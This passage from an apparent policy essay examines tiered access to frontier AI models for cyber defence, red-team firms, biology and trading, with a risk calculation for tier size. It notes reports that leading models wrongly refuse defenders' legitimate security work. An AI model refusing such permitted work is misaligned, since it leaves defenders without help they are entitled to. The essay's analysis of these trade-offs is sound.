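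Such checks will keep out some honest people, including independent researchers, and let in some dangerous ones. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefense laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001, and someone with that job would probably pass. Verification therefore makes sense for the middle category of questions, but a job title shouldn't be enough for the most dangerous topics.

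### Who pays for selective access

The first to be harmed by restricted access are the defenders who don't get it. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced security tools. Glasswing had about 200 members in June, or at most about one for every thousand in that estimate. Those members look after software that many others rely on, so the protection extends beyond them, but a hospital with its own old software still has to protect itself.

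Defenders also lose time when models wrongly block their work. Many reported high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Attackers with an open-weight model avoid this problem, so these blocks can slow defenders more than attackers.

Established firms find it easier to qualify for Red Team Access. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply evidence of recent work. These checks are sensible, but a good new firm will have trouble meeting them. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company also considers whether an applicant's location could let a government force it to hand over its access, and takes more care with organisations that mainly serve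 military, intelligence or police customers.

Another concern is dependence on a few companies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that security firms competed for decades mainly on staff, data and equipment, but now also need access to models. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw that access at its sole discretion, and in June its customers lost two models almost overnight.

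Anthropic also competes with some of the firms whose access it decides. Its own scanning product, Claude Security, runs on Mythos 5.2, but other companies can't yet get approval to sell a product in which customers prompt the model directly. That rule has a safety reason, since such a product could pass restricted abilities to unvetted people. But Anthropic also profits from the rule, so an outside body should be able to review its refusals.

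### What the developers reply

Anthropic said in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing a model like Mythos Preview. On that view, without selective access, attackers would have had the model too. This was a good argument in April, when few other models came close to Mythos Preview, but it became weaker as GPT-5.5 and then GLM-5.3 appeared.

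The developers also say they want the tiers to widen. OpenAI's *Daybreak* argues that defensive abilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few", and its *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* argues that defenders have less and less time to prepare. OpenAI also opposed making government approval of customers a long-term practice. It says that buying a contract doesn't guarantee a place in Daybreak.

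Their record partly supports them. Within six months, Anthropic went from 50 chosen partners to open applications, and it now aims to review requests for the lowest tier within two days. It has also promised $35 million in credits for open-source security. In Fable 5.1, it reduced interruptions from its security safeguards by about 60%, partly by letting everyone use the model to find vulnerabilities, though not to build exploits. But this record doesn't establish who should make these decisions. Selective access lets a company limit misuse while selling its most valuable product, so its own explanation of why a tier is still necessary isn't enough.

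However, there is a limit to how far a tier can widen. Suppose that each approved user has a 0.1% chance per year of misusing their access or having it stolen. The chance of at least one such case in a year is 2.5% among 25 users, about 7% among 75, and over 99% among 5,000. That explains why the most powerful tiers have the fewest seats. It also explains the physical keys and the monitoring, since a developer can shut down a stolen account if it notices the theft.

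### Would a tier make sense for trading?

A restriction on trading would transfer money from some people to others without making anyone safer. In the earlier example, a better model adds a tenth of a percentage point to the annual return of an imaginary $30 billion fund. If the fund had the model to itself for six months, it would earn about $15 million extra, at other investors' expense. Even Argon's 13 days would be worth about $1 million.

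Nobody has proposed such a tier, but one can arise by accident. When a developer restricts a whole model because it can hack, it also restricts who can use the model to analyse companies. The roughly 20 customers who first got GPT-5.6 Sol could have used it for any kind of research, and because OpenAI didn't name them, traders couldn't know whether a competitor was among them.

Some financial firms have good reasons to get early access. Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, joined Glasswing, according to SecurityWeek. Everyone who trades on the exchange benefits if it has fewer flaws. The investment firm Millennium tested Fable 5.1 before its release, and the model found the cause of a rare crash that had puzzled the firm's engineers for years. There is no public sign that either firm used its access to trade better.

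The simplest remedy is to restrict the dangerous tasks and leave the rest of the model open. Fable is the same model as Mythos, so a trading firm without special access already gets the same help with market research as a Glasswing member. If a developer has to restrict a whole model, it could publish the names of early users and forbid them to use the model for trading until the public release. Usage records would help enforce the ban, although it can be hard to tell research for a trade from other financial work.

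### Which rule suits which work?

**Building exploits against well-defended software** is the task that best justifies an access tier based on how far frontier models lead. Such a tier should admit other defenders early, and its restrictions on each task should end when open-weight models catch up on that task.

Nearly everyone should be allowed to use models for **finding and repairing flaws**. AISLE's results suggest that attackers can already do much of the searching with cheap models, while defenders need as much help as possible. The ability to build exploits for flaws that a patch has already revealed has spread too, so money would do more good if it went into getting updates installed faster.

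In biology, access rules should be based on the topic and the user, because a dangerous answer is just as dangerous when it comes from an older model.

Fraud and mass persuasion don't justify restricting the best models, because ordinary models are good enough for both. Developers can do more by watching for suspicious behavior, such as one account running thousands of fake dating profiles.

These customer tiers don't cover a developer's own staff. Toh's argument for controls on internal use is strongest in the weeks before a release, when the frontier advantage is largest. A developer that makes outside testers use security keys and keeps records of their work could apply the same measures to its own employees.
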